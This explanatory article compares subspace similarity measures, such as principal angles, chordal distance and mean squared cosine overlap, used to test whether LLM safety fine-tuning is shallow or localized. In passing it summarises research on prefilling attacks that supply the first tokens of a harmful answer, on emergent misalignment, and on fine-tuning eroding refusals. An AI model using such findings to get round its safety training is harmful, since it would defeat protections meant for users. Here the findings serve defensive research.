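# Choosing a subspace similarity measure to test whether fine-tuning is shallow or localized

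## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning is shallow or localized?

A subspace similarity measure is a number that describes how closely two subspaces, flat regions inside a high-dimensional space, align. Researchers who study large language models use these measures to support claims about training, for instance that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests changes it only slightly, or only in a few directions. Several measures are in common use, and they can give different results for the same pair of subspaces. The right measure depends on the claim, and "shallow" and "localized" can each refer to several different claims.

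### Weights, activations and updates

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in much of this research, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer changes the list mostly by multiplying it by matrices. The entries of these matrices are the weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The lists passing through the layers are the activations, which differ from prompt to prompt.

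Developers first train a base model to predict text. Fine-tuning is any training after that, and safety fine-tuning is the part meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. The result is the aligned model. The update from any stage of training is the weights after it minus the weights before it, $\Delta = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$, with one $\Delta$ for each weight matrix in the model.

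### Directions in a matrix

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A subspace is a flat region through the origin of that space, such as a line or a plane, made of all combinations of a few directions. An orthonormal basis for the subspace is a set of directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1, whose combinations fill it. If the columns of $U$ are such a basis, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ projects onto the subspace, meaning it sends every point to the nearest point in the subspace.

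The usual way to get a subspace out of an update is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum

$$\Delta = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each term of the singular value decomposition takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and puts the result along $u_i$. The right singular vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal input directions, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are orthogonal output directions. The top $k$ directions have the $k$ largest singular values, and no other $k$ directions account for more of the matrix. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

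How much a subspace accounts for is the energy captured, $\|P\Delta\|_F^2 / \|\Delta\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Take

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and its top direction is the diagonal, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Projecting onto the diagonal turns every entry into 1.5. The squared entries then sum to $4 \times 1.5^2 = 9$, compared with 10 in the original matrix, so this direction captures 90% of the energy. Projecting onto the first axis keeps only the top row and captures 50%.

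All four entries of this change are non-zero, but nearly all of it lies in one direction. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) use a 2 × 2 matrix to make the same point about safety, which they argue is spread over many individual weights but compact in a better-chosen basis. Calling a change "localized" therefore means little without specifying what it is localized in, such as individual weights or directions.

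### What the two words cover

Researchers have used them for at least five claims:

1. The change affects only the first few tokens of the model's output.
2. The change lies in a few layers.
3. The change has low rank.
4. The change leaves the model's main directions in place, so that the top singular directions of each weight matrix are nearly the same before and after.
5. The change occupies a subspace that other abilities do not use.

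None of these implies another. A small case separates low rank from undisturbed main directions. Let the original weight matrix be

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose main direction is the first axis. Now change the lower-left entry from 0 to 10. The update has rank one, the lowest there is, yet the main output direction swings round by 45 degrees. (The main input direction moves by less than 3.) Alternatively, make every entry of $W$ 10% larger. That update has full rank and no direction moves at all.

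A change can also have one of these other properties without another. A rank-one update in each of 32 layers has low rank but is not confined to a few layers, while a complete rewrite of one layer is confined to that layer but does not have low rank. And if training on arithmetic happened to produce the same rank-one update as training on refusals, the safety change would have low rank but would share its entire subspace with arithmetic.

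In real models too, an update can look localized by one measure and not by another. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on rewards or preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, but the changed weights lay in nearly every layer, and the update matrices had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. This is possible because even a very sparse update can have full rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 update that changes every diagonal entry and nothing else has full rank, though it changes only one weight in 4,096.

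The count of unchanged weights is unreliable because most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format so coarse that rounding erases small changes to large weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) redid the count with a test suited to the format. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against at most 19% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. When they raised the learning rate, making the hidden changes large enough to register, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Rounding could well inflate the measured rank of the update too, since setting scattered entries of a low-rank matrix to zero usually gives it a much higher rank. Effective rank is a better measure because it ignores very small singular values.

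A low-rank change can also affect behaviour broadly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies a setup from earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The setup uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the weights and trains an added matrix of fixed low rank, called an adapter. One rank-one adapter was enough to produce the broad effect. The experimenter sets the adapter's rank before training, so its low rank is not a finding.

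"Localized" can also mean that a behaviour depends on only a few of a model's components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work tracing safety behaviour to 50 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), to 5% of neurons, and even to a single neuron. The paper treats these findings as the mechanistic continuation of the finding about first tokens. But how many components a behaviour depends on is a separate question from which tokens it affects, since a refusal that depends on one neuron might act on the two-hundredth token as readily as on the first.

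### The first few tokens

The best-known use of "shallow" refers only to a model's outputs. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few output tokens. They ran 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers through base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between the two versions, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later. When they also began the base Llama 2 7B's answers with "I cannot fulfill", it gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time instead of 68.6%.

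Training can change this kind of depth. In the earlier version of their paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The success rate of an attack that supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening with a different training schedule, which raised the suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on a log-probability scale.

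No subspace measure tests whether fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model applies the same weight matrices at every token, so the overlap between two weight updates contains no information about token position. Whether an update shifts the output at a given token depends on the activations there. Those activations can carry safety information at later tokens even if the output changes mainly at the first few. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and reading the activations at that marker. These activations separated safe from unsafe content throughout the generation. A high or low overlap score therefore neither supports nor undermines the finding of Qi and colleagues, though writers on subspaces often cite the two together.

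### Why the answer matters

Fine-tuning an aligned model on new data often weakens its refusals, even when the data are harmless. Many proposed defences try to find the part of the model responsible for safe behaviour and protect it.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) collects activations at a layer on harmful prompts, uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they hardly vary, and projects every later weight update onto those directions. This keeps the layer's output on harmful prompts almost unchanged. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead protects general capability during safety training, by estimating a subspace that matters for that capability and removing the part of each safety update that lies in it.

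Both need something like the last claim on the list, because if safety and usefulness run along the same directions, a defence that protects one will obstruct the other. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that the two do share directions. If so, it would not help the defender that the change is low-rank or confined to the first few tokens.

Kim and colleagues' results show how much the choice of basis can matter. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new task, a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B had a harm score of 53.84 (lower is safer), averaged over four kinds of attack. Freezing 10% of the weights, picked for their relevance to safety, lowered the score to 33.95, and freezing half of the weights lowered it to 18.43. Kim and colleagues then rotated each matrix into a basis built from the model's activations on harmful prompts and refusals. Freezing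 10% of the coefficients in that basis gave a score of 14.67. This is good evidence that safety is easier to protect in some bases than in others, but weaker evidence that safety has directions of its own, because the model can still learn the new task using the other 90% of its coefficients.

### From a model to a number

Reporting an overlap requires at least six choices: whether to compare weights or activations, which inputs to use, which layer to examine, how many directions to keep, which baseline to compare against, and how to summarize the result.

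Ponkshe and colleagues measured both weights and activations. For weights, they tried two updates to represent safety: the aligned model minus the base model, and a model tuned only on safe responses minus the base model. The subspace of an update can also be defined by either its left or its right singular vectors. Their text describes the safety subspace as the span of the right singular vectors, but their formula uses the left ones. This choice can change the measured similarity. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compares adapter updates with a rank-one target and finds that the angle is consistently smaller on the left than on the right.

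Activations exist only for particular inputs, so a subspace computed from them depends on the prompts and the token chosen. Ponkshe and colleagues used 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text, and kept the activation at the last generated token. The result also depends on what is measured in the activations. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), fine-tuning disturbed certain layers of a small model more than twice as much on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, yet a simple classifier still detected harmful requests from the activations with a score of 0.98.

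Which layers appear to matter most depends on the method used to find them. The abstract of *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* places the crucial layers in a contiguous block in the middle. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scales the weights of one layer at a time, counts refusals, and identifies the 13th layer in Llama 3 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures update size instead and finds larger relative changes in deeper layers after its own safety training. Update size is probably the least reliable guide of these. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), which concerns general fine-tuning, changes grew toward the upper layers, but the amount of change in the middle layers best tracked gains in accuracy. This is a correlation, but it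 is enough to rule out inferring a layer's importance directly from the size of its update.

The number of directions, $k$, can be a fixed fraction of the maximum or the number needed to capture a stated share of the energy. Ponkshe and colleagues used a fraction of the maximum for their projections and a share of the energy for their overlaps, and tried a range of values for each. A single value would not be very informative, because any two subspaces overlap more as they grow, and overlap completely once one of them fills the space.

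This is why a baseline is needed, and the choice of baseline can make the same number look low or high. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding "safety regions", meaning sets of weights, neurons, layers or adapter weights. They could not reproduce the method that works by layers. They ran each of the others on ten datasets and divided the part common to all ten regions by their union. In one setting, with the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B Chat, the result was 0.29. Li and colleagues compare their results with an ideal of 1 and call most of them low to moderate. By a simple calculation that is not theirs, ten random picks of 1% of seven billion weights would almost certainly have no weight in common, so these regions overlap far more than chance would produce, even though they change with the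 dataset. Some of the overlap is not specific to safety, since the figure fell to 0.18 once Li and colleagues removed weights that also matter for ordinary requests.

The last step is to summarize the comparison as a number. Ponkshe and colleagues used energy captured to compare an update with a subspace, and mean squared cosine overlap, which they called "mode subspace overlap", to compare two subspaces. Two subspaces have a list of principal angles between them, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The mean squared cosine overlap averages the squared cosines of all these angles, while other measures use only the smallest or largest angle.

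## How can two summaries of the same angles disagree?

One angle fully describes how two lines through the origin relate. Two planes need two angles, and two ten-dimensional subspaces need ten. A similarity measure reduces those ten angles to one number, so very different sets of angles can get the same score, and two measures can rank the same sets differently.

### Principal angles

The floor and one wall of a room meet in a line, so the smallest angle between a direction in the floor and a direction in the wall is 0°. Each surface also has a direction perpendicular to that line, and these two directions are at right angles to each other. The two principal angles are therefore 0° and 90°.

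The general definition repeats the same search. Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ be two subspaces of dimension $k$. Among all unit vectors $p$ in $\mathcal{A}$ and $q$ in $\mathcal{B}$, find the pair with the smallest angle between them. Call the pair $p_1, q_1$ and the angle $\theta_1$. Then search again, using only vectors at right angles to those already found:

$$\cos\theta_i = \max_{p \in \mathcal{A},\; q \in \mathcal{B}} p^\top q, \qquad \|p\| = \|q\| = 1, \quad p \perp p_1, \dots, p_{i-1}, \quad q \perp q_1, \dots, q_{i-1}.$$

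After $k$ rounds, the search produces the principal angles $0 \le \theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_k \le 90°$, which Camille Jordan introduced in 1875.

In practice, one singular value decomposition replaces the search. Let the columns of the matrices $A$ and $B$ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The unit vectors in $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are $Ax$ and $By$ for unit vectors $x$ and $y$, so the quantity to maximize is $x^\top (A^\top B)\, y$. Its maximum is the largest singular value of the small $k \times k$ matrix $A^\top B$. The later rounds of the search give the other singular values in order, so $\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(A^\top B)$.

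*Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) gives accurate ways to compute these angles. Small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, because the cosine hardly changes near 0°. An error of 0.001 in the cosine turns a true 0° into 2.6°. Standard software such as SciPy therefore recomputes angles below 45° from their sines. Anyone counting the angles that are exactly zero has to allow for this numerical error.

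Principal angles compare whole subspaces and do not depend on the order or strength of the directions inside them. If fine-tuning swapped the top two singular directions of a weight matrix, the plane they span would not change, and both angles would be 0°. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses the full list of angles to measure how far fine-tuning rotates a model's weight matrices, and takes $\theta_i = 0$ to mean that the $i$-th principal direction survived. This is true of the paired directions $p_i, q_i$, but the $i$-th singular direction may still have changed. The paper also describes keeping all the singular vectors. Taken literally, this would make every angle zero for a square matrix, since each full set spans the whole space. The angles are informative only when $k$, the number of singular vectors kept, is smaller than the dimension of the space.

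### Why the angles are enough

In *Schubert Varieties and Distances Between Subspaces of Different Dimensions*, Ye and Lim (2014) state a theorem about distances between subspaces of equal dimension. If a distance does not change when both subspaces are rotated together, it must be a function of the principal angles.

The reason is easiest to see from a standard position that Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, describe. Provided $k$ is at most half the dimension of the space, some rotation puts the first subspace along the first $k$ axes $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and gives the second subspace the basis vectors

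$$\cos\theta_i \, e_i + \sin\theta_i \, e_{k+i}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

This description uses only the angles. If two pairs of subspaces have the same angles, one pair can therefore be rotated onto the other, and any distance that ignores rotation must give both pairs the same value. So people who accept rotation invariance can disagree only about which function of the angles to use.

Some measures used in this field fall outside the theorem. The share of individual weights that training leaves unchanged depends on the axes, so a rotation changes it. Energy captured depends on an update's singular values as well as its subspace. Two updates can span the same ten-dimensional subspace but concentrate their energy in different directions within it.

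Ye and Lim show, however, that placing the same two subspaces in a larger space leaves the standard distances between them unchanged. Ten angles of 45° give the same scores in 20 dimensions as in 4,096, although two random subspaces would be far less likely to lie this close together in the larger space.

### Eight summaries

| Summary | Formula | Range | What it ignores or plays down |
|---|---|---|---|
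| Smallest angle | $\theta_1$ | 0° to 90° | All the other angles |
| Mean angle | $\frac{1}{k}\sum \theta_i$ | 0° to 90° | How the angles are spread around their mean |
| Largest angle | $\theta_k$ | 0° to 90° | All the other angles |
| Grassmann (geodesic) distance | $\sqrt{\sum \theta_i^2}$ | 0 to $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{k}$ | Small angles, when others are large |
| Chordal distance | $\sqrt{\sum \sin^2\theta_i}$ | 0 to $\sqrt{k}$ | Differences among angles near 0° and among angles near 90° |
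| Largest-angle distance | $\sin\theta_k$ | 0 to 1 | All the other angles |
| Mean cosine | $\frac{1}{k}\sum \cos\theta_i$ | 0 to 1 | Differences among angles near 0° |
| Mean squared cosine overlap | $\frac{1}{k}\sum \cos^2\theta_i$ | 0 to 1 | Differences among angles near 0° and among angles near 90° |

Closer subspaces give higher values in the last two rows, which are similarities, and lower values in the other six. With angles in radians, the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace into the other.

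Unlike the other distances in the table, the smallest angle is not a metric. A metric is zero only when the two objects are identical, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. The smallest angle meets neither condition. In a four-dimensional space, for example, plane X could contain the first and second axes, Y the second and third, and Z the third and fourth. X and Y share an axis, as do Y and Z, so the smallest angle in each pair is 0° even though the planes differ. But every direction in X is at right angles to every direction in Z, so their smallest angle is 90°.

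This could mislead someone following a model through several stages of training. The smallest angle between the subspaces at consecutive stages could be 0° every time, even if the first and last subspaces had nothing in common. Mandolesi (2023), in *Asymmetric Geometry of Total Grassmannians*, notes that some authors have nevertheless treated the sine of the smallest angle as a metric.

The smallest angle can be useful even though it is not a metric. Hamm and Lee (2008), in *Grassmann Discriminant Analysis*, compared these distances for recognizing faces and objects, where each set of photographs defines a subspace. They suggest that the smallest angle may be robust when the data are noisy. If all the subspaces lie close together, however, the smallest angle will be near zero for most pairs, and the largest angle may separate them better. They expect a distance that uses all the angles to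 behave somewhere between the two. They advise looking at how the angles in the data are distributed before choosing a distance.

The largest angle is the strictest measure of closeness. If it is 5°, every direction in each subspace lies within 5° of the other subspace. But a large value can come from a single direction. If one direction has turned by 90° and ninety-nine others have not moved, the largest angle is still 90°. Mandolesi warns that measures of this kind are too rough for applications where many small differences matter more than one large one. Fine-tuning may well be such an application, at least when the claim is about the general shape of a change.

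### Three pairs of subspaces

A hypothetical example shows how far the summaries can diverge. Take ten-dimensional subspaces in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B:

- In pair P, one angle is 0° and nine are 90°. The subspaces share one direction exactly and are otherwise at right angles.
- In pair Q, all ten angles are 71.6°. The subspaces share no direction, but every direction in one leans slightly toward the other.
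- In pair R, all ten angles are 45°.

The formulas give these values:

| Summary | Pair P | Pair Q | Pair R | Closest to farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 0° | 71.6° | 45° | P, R, Q |
| Mean angle | 81° | 71.6° | 45° | R, Q, P |
| Largest angle | 90° | 71.6° | 45° | R, Q, P |
| Grassmann (geodesic) distance | 4.71 | 3.95 | 2.48 | R, Q, P |
| Chordal distance | 3 | 3 | 2.24 | R, then P and Q tied |
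| Largest-angle distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | R, Q, P |
| Mean cosine | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 | R, Q, P |
| Mean squared cosine overlap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | R, then P and Q tied |
| Directions shared exactly | 1 | 0 | 0 | P, then Q and R tied |

Pairs P and Q tie on what are probably the two most common measures in work on language models, but P is much closer by the smallest angle and Q is closer by the mean angle. Pair R is closer than P by every average, yet only P has a shared direction. So P ranks above R if the question is whether safety training and some other training have any direction in common, but R ranks above P if the question is how much they overlap overall.

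What the tie hides becomes clear from projecting vectors from one subspace onto the other. Write a unit vector in $\mathcal{A}$ as $c_1 p_1 + \dots + c_k p_k$. After projection onto $\mathcal{B}$ its squared length is

$$c_1^2\cos^2\theta_1 + \dots + c_k^2\cos^2\theta_k.$$

In pair Q, every vector keeps exactly 10% of its squared length. In pair P, a vector along the shared direction keeps all of its squared length, and a vector along any of the other nine directions keeps none. The mean squared cosine overlap is the average over the ten directions, which is 10% for both pairs.

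Real updates do not spread their energy evenly across directions, so the difference can be large. Suppose a safety update has 90% of its energy in one of its ten directions and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. In pair Q, the other subspace captures 10% of the update's energy. In pair P, it captures 90% if the shared direction is the strong one and about 1% if it is a weak one. The overlap is 0.1 in all three cases, which is a good reason to report the energy captured alongside it, as Ponkshe and colleagues did.

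P and Q are also the two extremes for the mean cosine. With ten angles and an overlap of 0.1, the mean cosine ranges from 0.10, when each cosine is either 0 or 1, to 0.32, when all the cosines are equal. Reporting the mean cosine and the overlap together therefore gives some idea of how unevenly the overlap is distributed, which neither number does alone.

Some distances multiply the cosines instead of adding them, and these work badly on lists like the ones above. The Binet–Cauchy distance is $\sqrt{1 - \prod \cos^2\theta_i}$. For pair P it equals 1, its maximum, because a single right angle makes the product zero. For Q it is less than a billionth below 1, and for R it is 0.9995. Mandolesi notes that such distances quickly approach their maximum when several angles are large or many are not too small. Subspaces taken from a model's weights often have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, so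 a Binet–Cauchy distance near 1 would be almost uninformative.

### A disagreement in a published result

The geodesic and chordal distances can also disagree in real problems. Conway and colleagues used a computer to search for arrangements of several planes in four-dimensional space that keep the two closest planes as far apart as possible. They ran the search once with each distance. For three planes, the best arrangement found by chordal distance has angles of 60° and 60° between each pair of planes, while the best found by geodesic distance has angles of 30° and 90°.

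| Angles between each two planes | Squared chordal distance | Squared geodesic distance | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° and 60° | 1.50 | 2.19 | 60° |
| 30° and 90° | 1.25 | 2.74 | 60° |

Two angles of 60° have the same mean as angles of 90° and 30°, so the mean angle does not distinguish the two arrangements. The sum of squared angles and the sum of squared sines disagree about them because they treat large angles differently. Raising one angle from 60° to 90° adds 1.37 to the sum of squared angles (in radians), and lowering the other to 30° subtracts only 0.82, so the sum rises. The same changes add 0.25 to the sum of squared sines and subtract 0.50, so that sum falls. The sine is already close to its maximum at 60°, so increasing the angle further adds little.

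Three planes are a typical case. Conway and colleagues list results for every number of planes from 2 to 24, and the best values found under the two distances coincide only for 2 and 6.

They concluded that chordal distance was the better definition, partly for a practical reason. As one line rotates past another, the angle between them rises to 90° and then falls, so the geodesic distance has a sharp corner there, which caused their search program a lot of trouble. The square of the chordal distance is smooth everywhere. *Nested Grassmannians for Dimensionality Reduction with Applications* (2020) chose chordal distance because it needs only matrix multiplication, whereas geodesic distance needs a singular value decomposition. Hamm and Lee favoured it, along with the Binet–Cauchy distance, because many standard learning algorithms can use both directly. These are sound reasons for building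 an algorithm on chordal distance, but they have no bearing on whether it measures what is being claimed about safety training.

There is some evidence from classification that an aggregate of the principal angles can miss information relevant to errors. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) found that when two classes of data each lie near their own subspace, the probability of a classifier confusing them depends more on the individual principal angles than on the chordal distance. *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS* (Mankovich, King and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods for computing a "median" of a collection of subspaces, one using chordal distance and the other geodesic distance. The chordal version appeared less sensitive to outliers, and its clusters were at least 10% purer on a set of videos. The two methods also used different algorithms, so the choice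 of distance may not account for the whole gain.

### Summaries that are the same number

Since $\sin^2\theta = 1 - \cos^2\theta$, the chordal distance and the mean squared cosine overlap are tied together exactly. Write $m$ for the overlap. Then

$$d_{\text{chordal}}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sin^2\theta_i = k - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i = k\,(1 - m).$$

For pairs P and Q this gives $10 \times (1 - 0.1) = 9$, the square of 3. At a fixed $k$, one measure always rises when the other falls, so reporting low chordal distance alongside high overlap adds no independent evidence.

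For instance, in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal representations before and after training using overlap, mean principal angle and chordal distance. They interpret high overlap, small angles and small distance as signs that training preserved the geometry. For subspaces of a given dimension, only the mean angle could have disagreed with the overlap.

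The same quantity has several names. The original paper on low-rank adapters, *LoRA* (2021), calls it subspace similarity and describes it as the reverse of a standard distance, the chordal distance $d$. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses it as an "alignment score". The appendix to *LoRA* contains an error in the formula for converting distance to similarity. It prints $\frac{1}{k}(1 - d^2)$ instead of $1 - d^2/k$. For pair Q, the printed formula would give −0.8, which is impossible, instead of 0.1. The paper's definition of the similarity is correct, so the error affects only readers who use the formula to convert between the two.

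Other papers use the square root of the mean squared cosine overlap. In *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters on six small tasks, such as counting the letters in a list and counting the numbers in a list, and compared the adapters' column subspaces using $\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\|A^\top B\|_F$. On this scale, pairs P and Q would score 0.32 instead of 0.10, and pair R would score 0.71 instead of 0.50. The square root never changes a ranking, but it makes a weak overlap look stronger. A score of 0.5 from Magakyan and colleagues is equivalent to a score of 0.25 from *LoRA*.

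The largest angle and its sine also always give the same ranking, because sine increases from 0° to 90°. The Procrustes distance, $2\sqrt{\sum \sin^2(\theta_i/2)}$, is equivalent to the mean cosine, because its square is $2k$ times one minus the mean cosine. The eight summaries in the table therefore amount to six different measures.

Overlap and chordal distance can rank pairs of subspaces differently when $k$ varies. Two ten-dimensional subspaces with an overlap of 0.5 have a chordal distance of 2.24, while two hundred-dimensional subspaces with an overlap of 0.9 have a chordal distance of 3.16. The second pair has the larger distance despite overlapping more, because its distance adds up a hundred terms instead of ten. Raw chordal distances are therefore a poor basis for comparing layers or models when a threshold, such as 95% of the energy, sets the number of directions, because that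 number will usually differ between them. Dividing the squared distance by $k$ removes the problem and gives one minus the overlap.

You can compute the overlap without calculating the angles, because it equals the sum of the squared entries of $A^\top B$ divided by $k$. The drawback is that researchers can report an overlap without ever seeing the angles. The extra singular value decomposition needed to find them takes little computing time for ten directions, or even a few hundred, and anyone with the full list of angles can calculate all eight summaries.

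### One name for two distances

Ye and Lim use "projection distance" for the largest-angle distance, $\sin\theta_k$, while Wang and colleagues use it for the chordal distance, $\sqrt{\sum\sin^2\theta_i}$. For pair P, the largest-angle distance is 1 and the chordal distance is 3. The choice also affects the ranking, because pairs P and Q tie on the chordal distance but Q is closer on the largest-angle distance.

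The confusion probably arises because both measure the size of the difference between two projection matrices, $AA^\top - BB^\top$, but they define size differently. *The Geometry of Algorithms with Orthogonality Constraints*, a 1998 paper by Edelman, Arias and Smith, gives them separate names. Its "projection 2-norm" is the largest singular value of the difference, which equals $\sin\theta_k$. Its "projection F-norm" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which equals the chordal distance. The shortened name "projection distance" could mean either one. More papers should define the term as *Nested Grassmannians for Dimensionality Reduction with Applications* does, by giving the formula and listing the names that other authors use for it.

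A value above 1 must be the chordal distance, since a sine cannot exceed 1. A value below 1 could be either the chordal distance or the sine of the largest angle. For example, suppose the reported projection distance between two ten-dimensional subspaces is 0.9. If it is the sine of the largest angle, some direction has turned by 64°. If it is the chordal distance, the mean squared cosine overlap is 0.92, so the subspaces nearly coincide.

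"Chordal distance" has the same problem. Conway and colleagues, Ye and Lim, and Mankovich and colleagues use the name for the formula with $\sin\theta_i$. *Grassmannian Learning* (2018) uses it for a formula with $\sin(\theta_i/2)$, which is the Procrustes distance up to a constant factor and so depends on the mean cosine. "Spectral distance" is worse. Ye and Lim use it for $2\sin(\theta_k/2)$, which depends only on the largest angle, but they report that some authors use it for the sine of the smallest angle. For pair P, the first definition gives 1.41, the highest possible value, and the second gives 0.

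## What does an intersection of two subspaces show?

The intersection of two subspaces is the set of directions that lie in both. Finding it seems the most direct way to test whether two kinds of training have anything in common, and in theory the principal angles are enough to find it. Ye and Lim state that if the first $m$ angles are zero and the next is not, then the paired directions $p_1, \dots, p_m$ span the intersection, which has dimension $m$. Pair P in the earlier example has one zero angle, so its two subspaces share exactly one line.

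Subspaces taken from a real model contain noise, however. The exact count then depends almost entirely on how many directions the researcher kept.

### Dimension alone can fix the count

Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ have dimensions $k$ and $l$ in a space of dimension $d$, and write $\mathcal{A}+\mathcal{B}$ for the smallest subspace that contains both. Then

$$\dim(\mathcal{A}\cap\mathcal{B}) = k + l - \dim(\mathcal{A}+\mathcal{B}).$$

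If two subspaces are generic, meaning they have no special alignment, $\mathcal{A}+\mathcal{B}$ has the largest possible dimension, the smaller of $k+l$ and $d$. The intersection therefore has dimension $k+l-d$, or zero if that is negative.

When $k+l$ is at most $d$, generic subspaces meet only at the origin, and noise removes even a true intersection. Suppose two training runs change a model along the same ten directions, and noise then tilts each direction a tenth of a degree out of the shared subspace. The exact intersection drops from ten dimensions to zero, but the mean squared cosine overlap still rounds to 1.00.

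When $k+l$ is more than $d$, the two subspaces must share some directions, and noise cannot remove this overlap. Two 2,500-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space share at least $2{,}500 + 2{,}500 - 4{,}096 = 904$ dimensions, or 36% of each subspace, whatever they represent.

Subspaces this large can easily arise in practice. The quarter-circle law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices, implies that a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise needs about 2,500 directions to capture 95% of its energy. At that threshold, the subspaces of two unrelated noise matrices would therefore have about 900 directions exactly in common. Keeping 99% of the energy instead can only raise this count, because Ye and Lim prove that adding directions to a subspace never increases any of the existing angles.

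### Replacing zero with a cut-off

The simplest way to handle noise is to count small angles as zero. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, count a direction as shared if the cosine of its angle is above 0.999, so the angle must be below 2.6°.

A second method projects from one subspace to the other and back. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) applies it to task vectors, which are updates from fine-tuning on particular tasks. Projecting $p_i$ onto $\mathcal{B}$ multiplies its length by $\cos\theta_i$. Projecting the result back onto $\mathcal{A}$ multiplies the length by $\cos\theta_i$ again and restores the original direction. So $p_i$ is an eigenvector of $P_{\mathcal{A}}P_{\mathcal{B}}$ with eigenvalue $\cos^2\theta_i$. Damirchi and colleagues call a direction shared if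 its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which means an angle below 22.8°.

They also compared this construction with one that thresholds the principal angles directly. Across 100 runs on synthetic task vectors, the two shared subspaces were less than 6° apart, and they take this as validation. But with matching cut-offs, both constructions should find the same vectors $p_i$, so the comparison mainly tests whether the computation is correct. Their noise test is more informative. They planted 100 shared directions in two synthetic matrices and recovered all of them without noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.4, the mean angle between the true and recovered directions stayed below 30°.

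For more than two tasks, Damirchi and colleagues multiply more projections together, so subspaces can need to be closer together to pass the same cut-off. For two lines 20° apart, the eigenvalue is $\cos^2 20° = 0.88$, which passes. For three lines, it is $\cos^3 20° = 0.83$, which fails even though every pair is still 20° apart.

A third approach builds a shared core from all the subspaces at once. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017) developed one such method, AJIVE, in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* to find patterns common to several sets of measurements on the same subjects. AJIVE places the subspaces' orthonormal bases side by side in one matrix and takes its singular value decomposition. Each squared singular value is the sum of the squared cosines between a candidate direction and each subspace. With $K$ subspaces, this sum reaches $K$ only if the direction lies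 in all of them.

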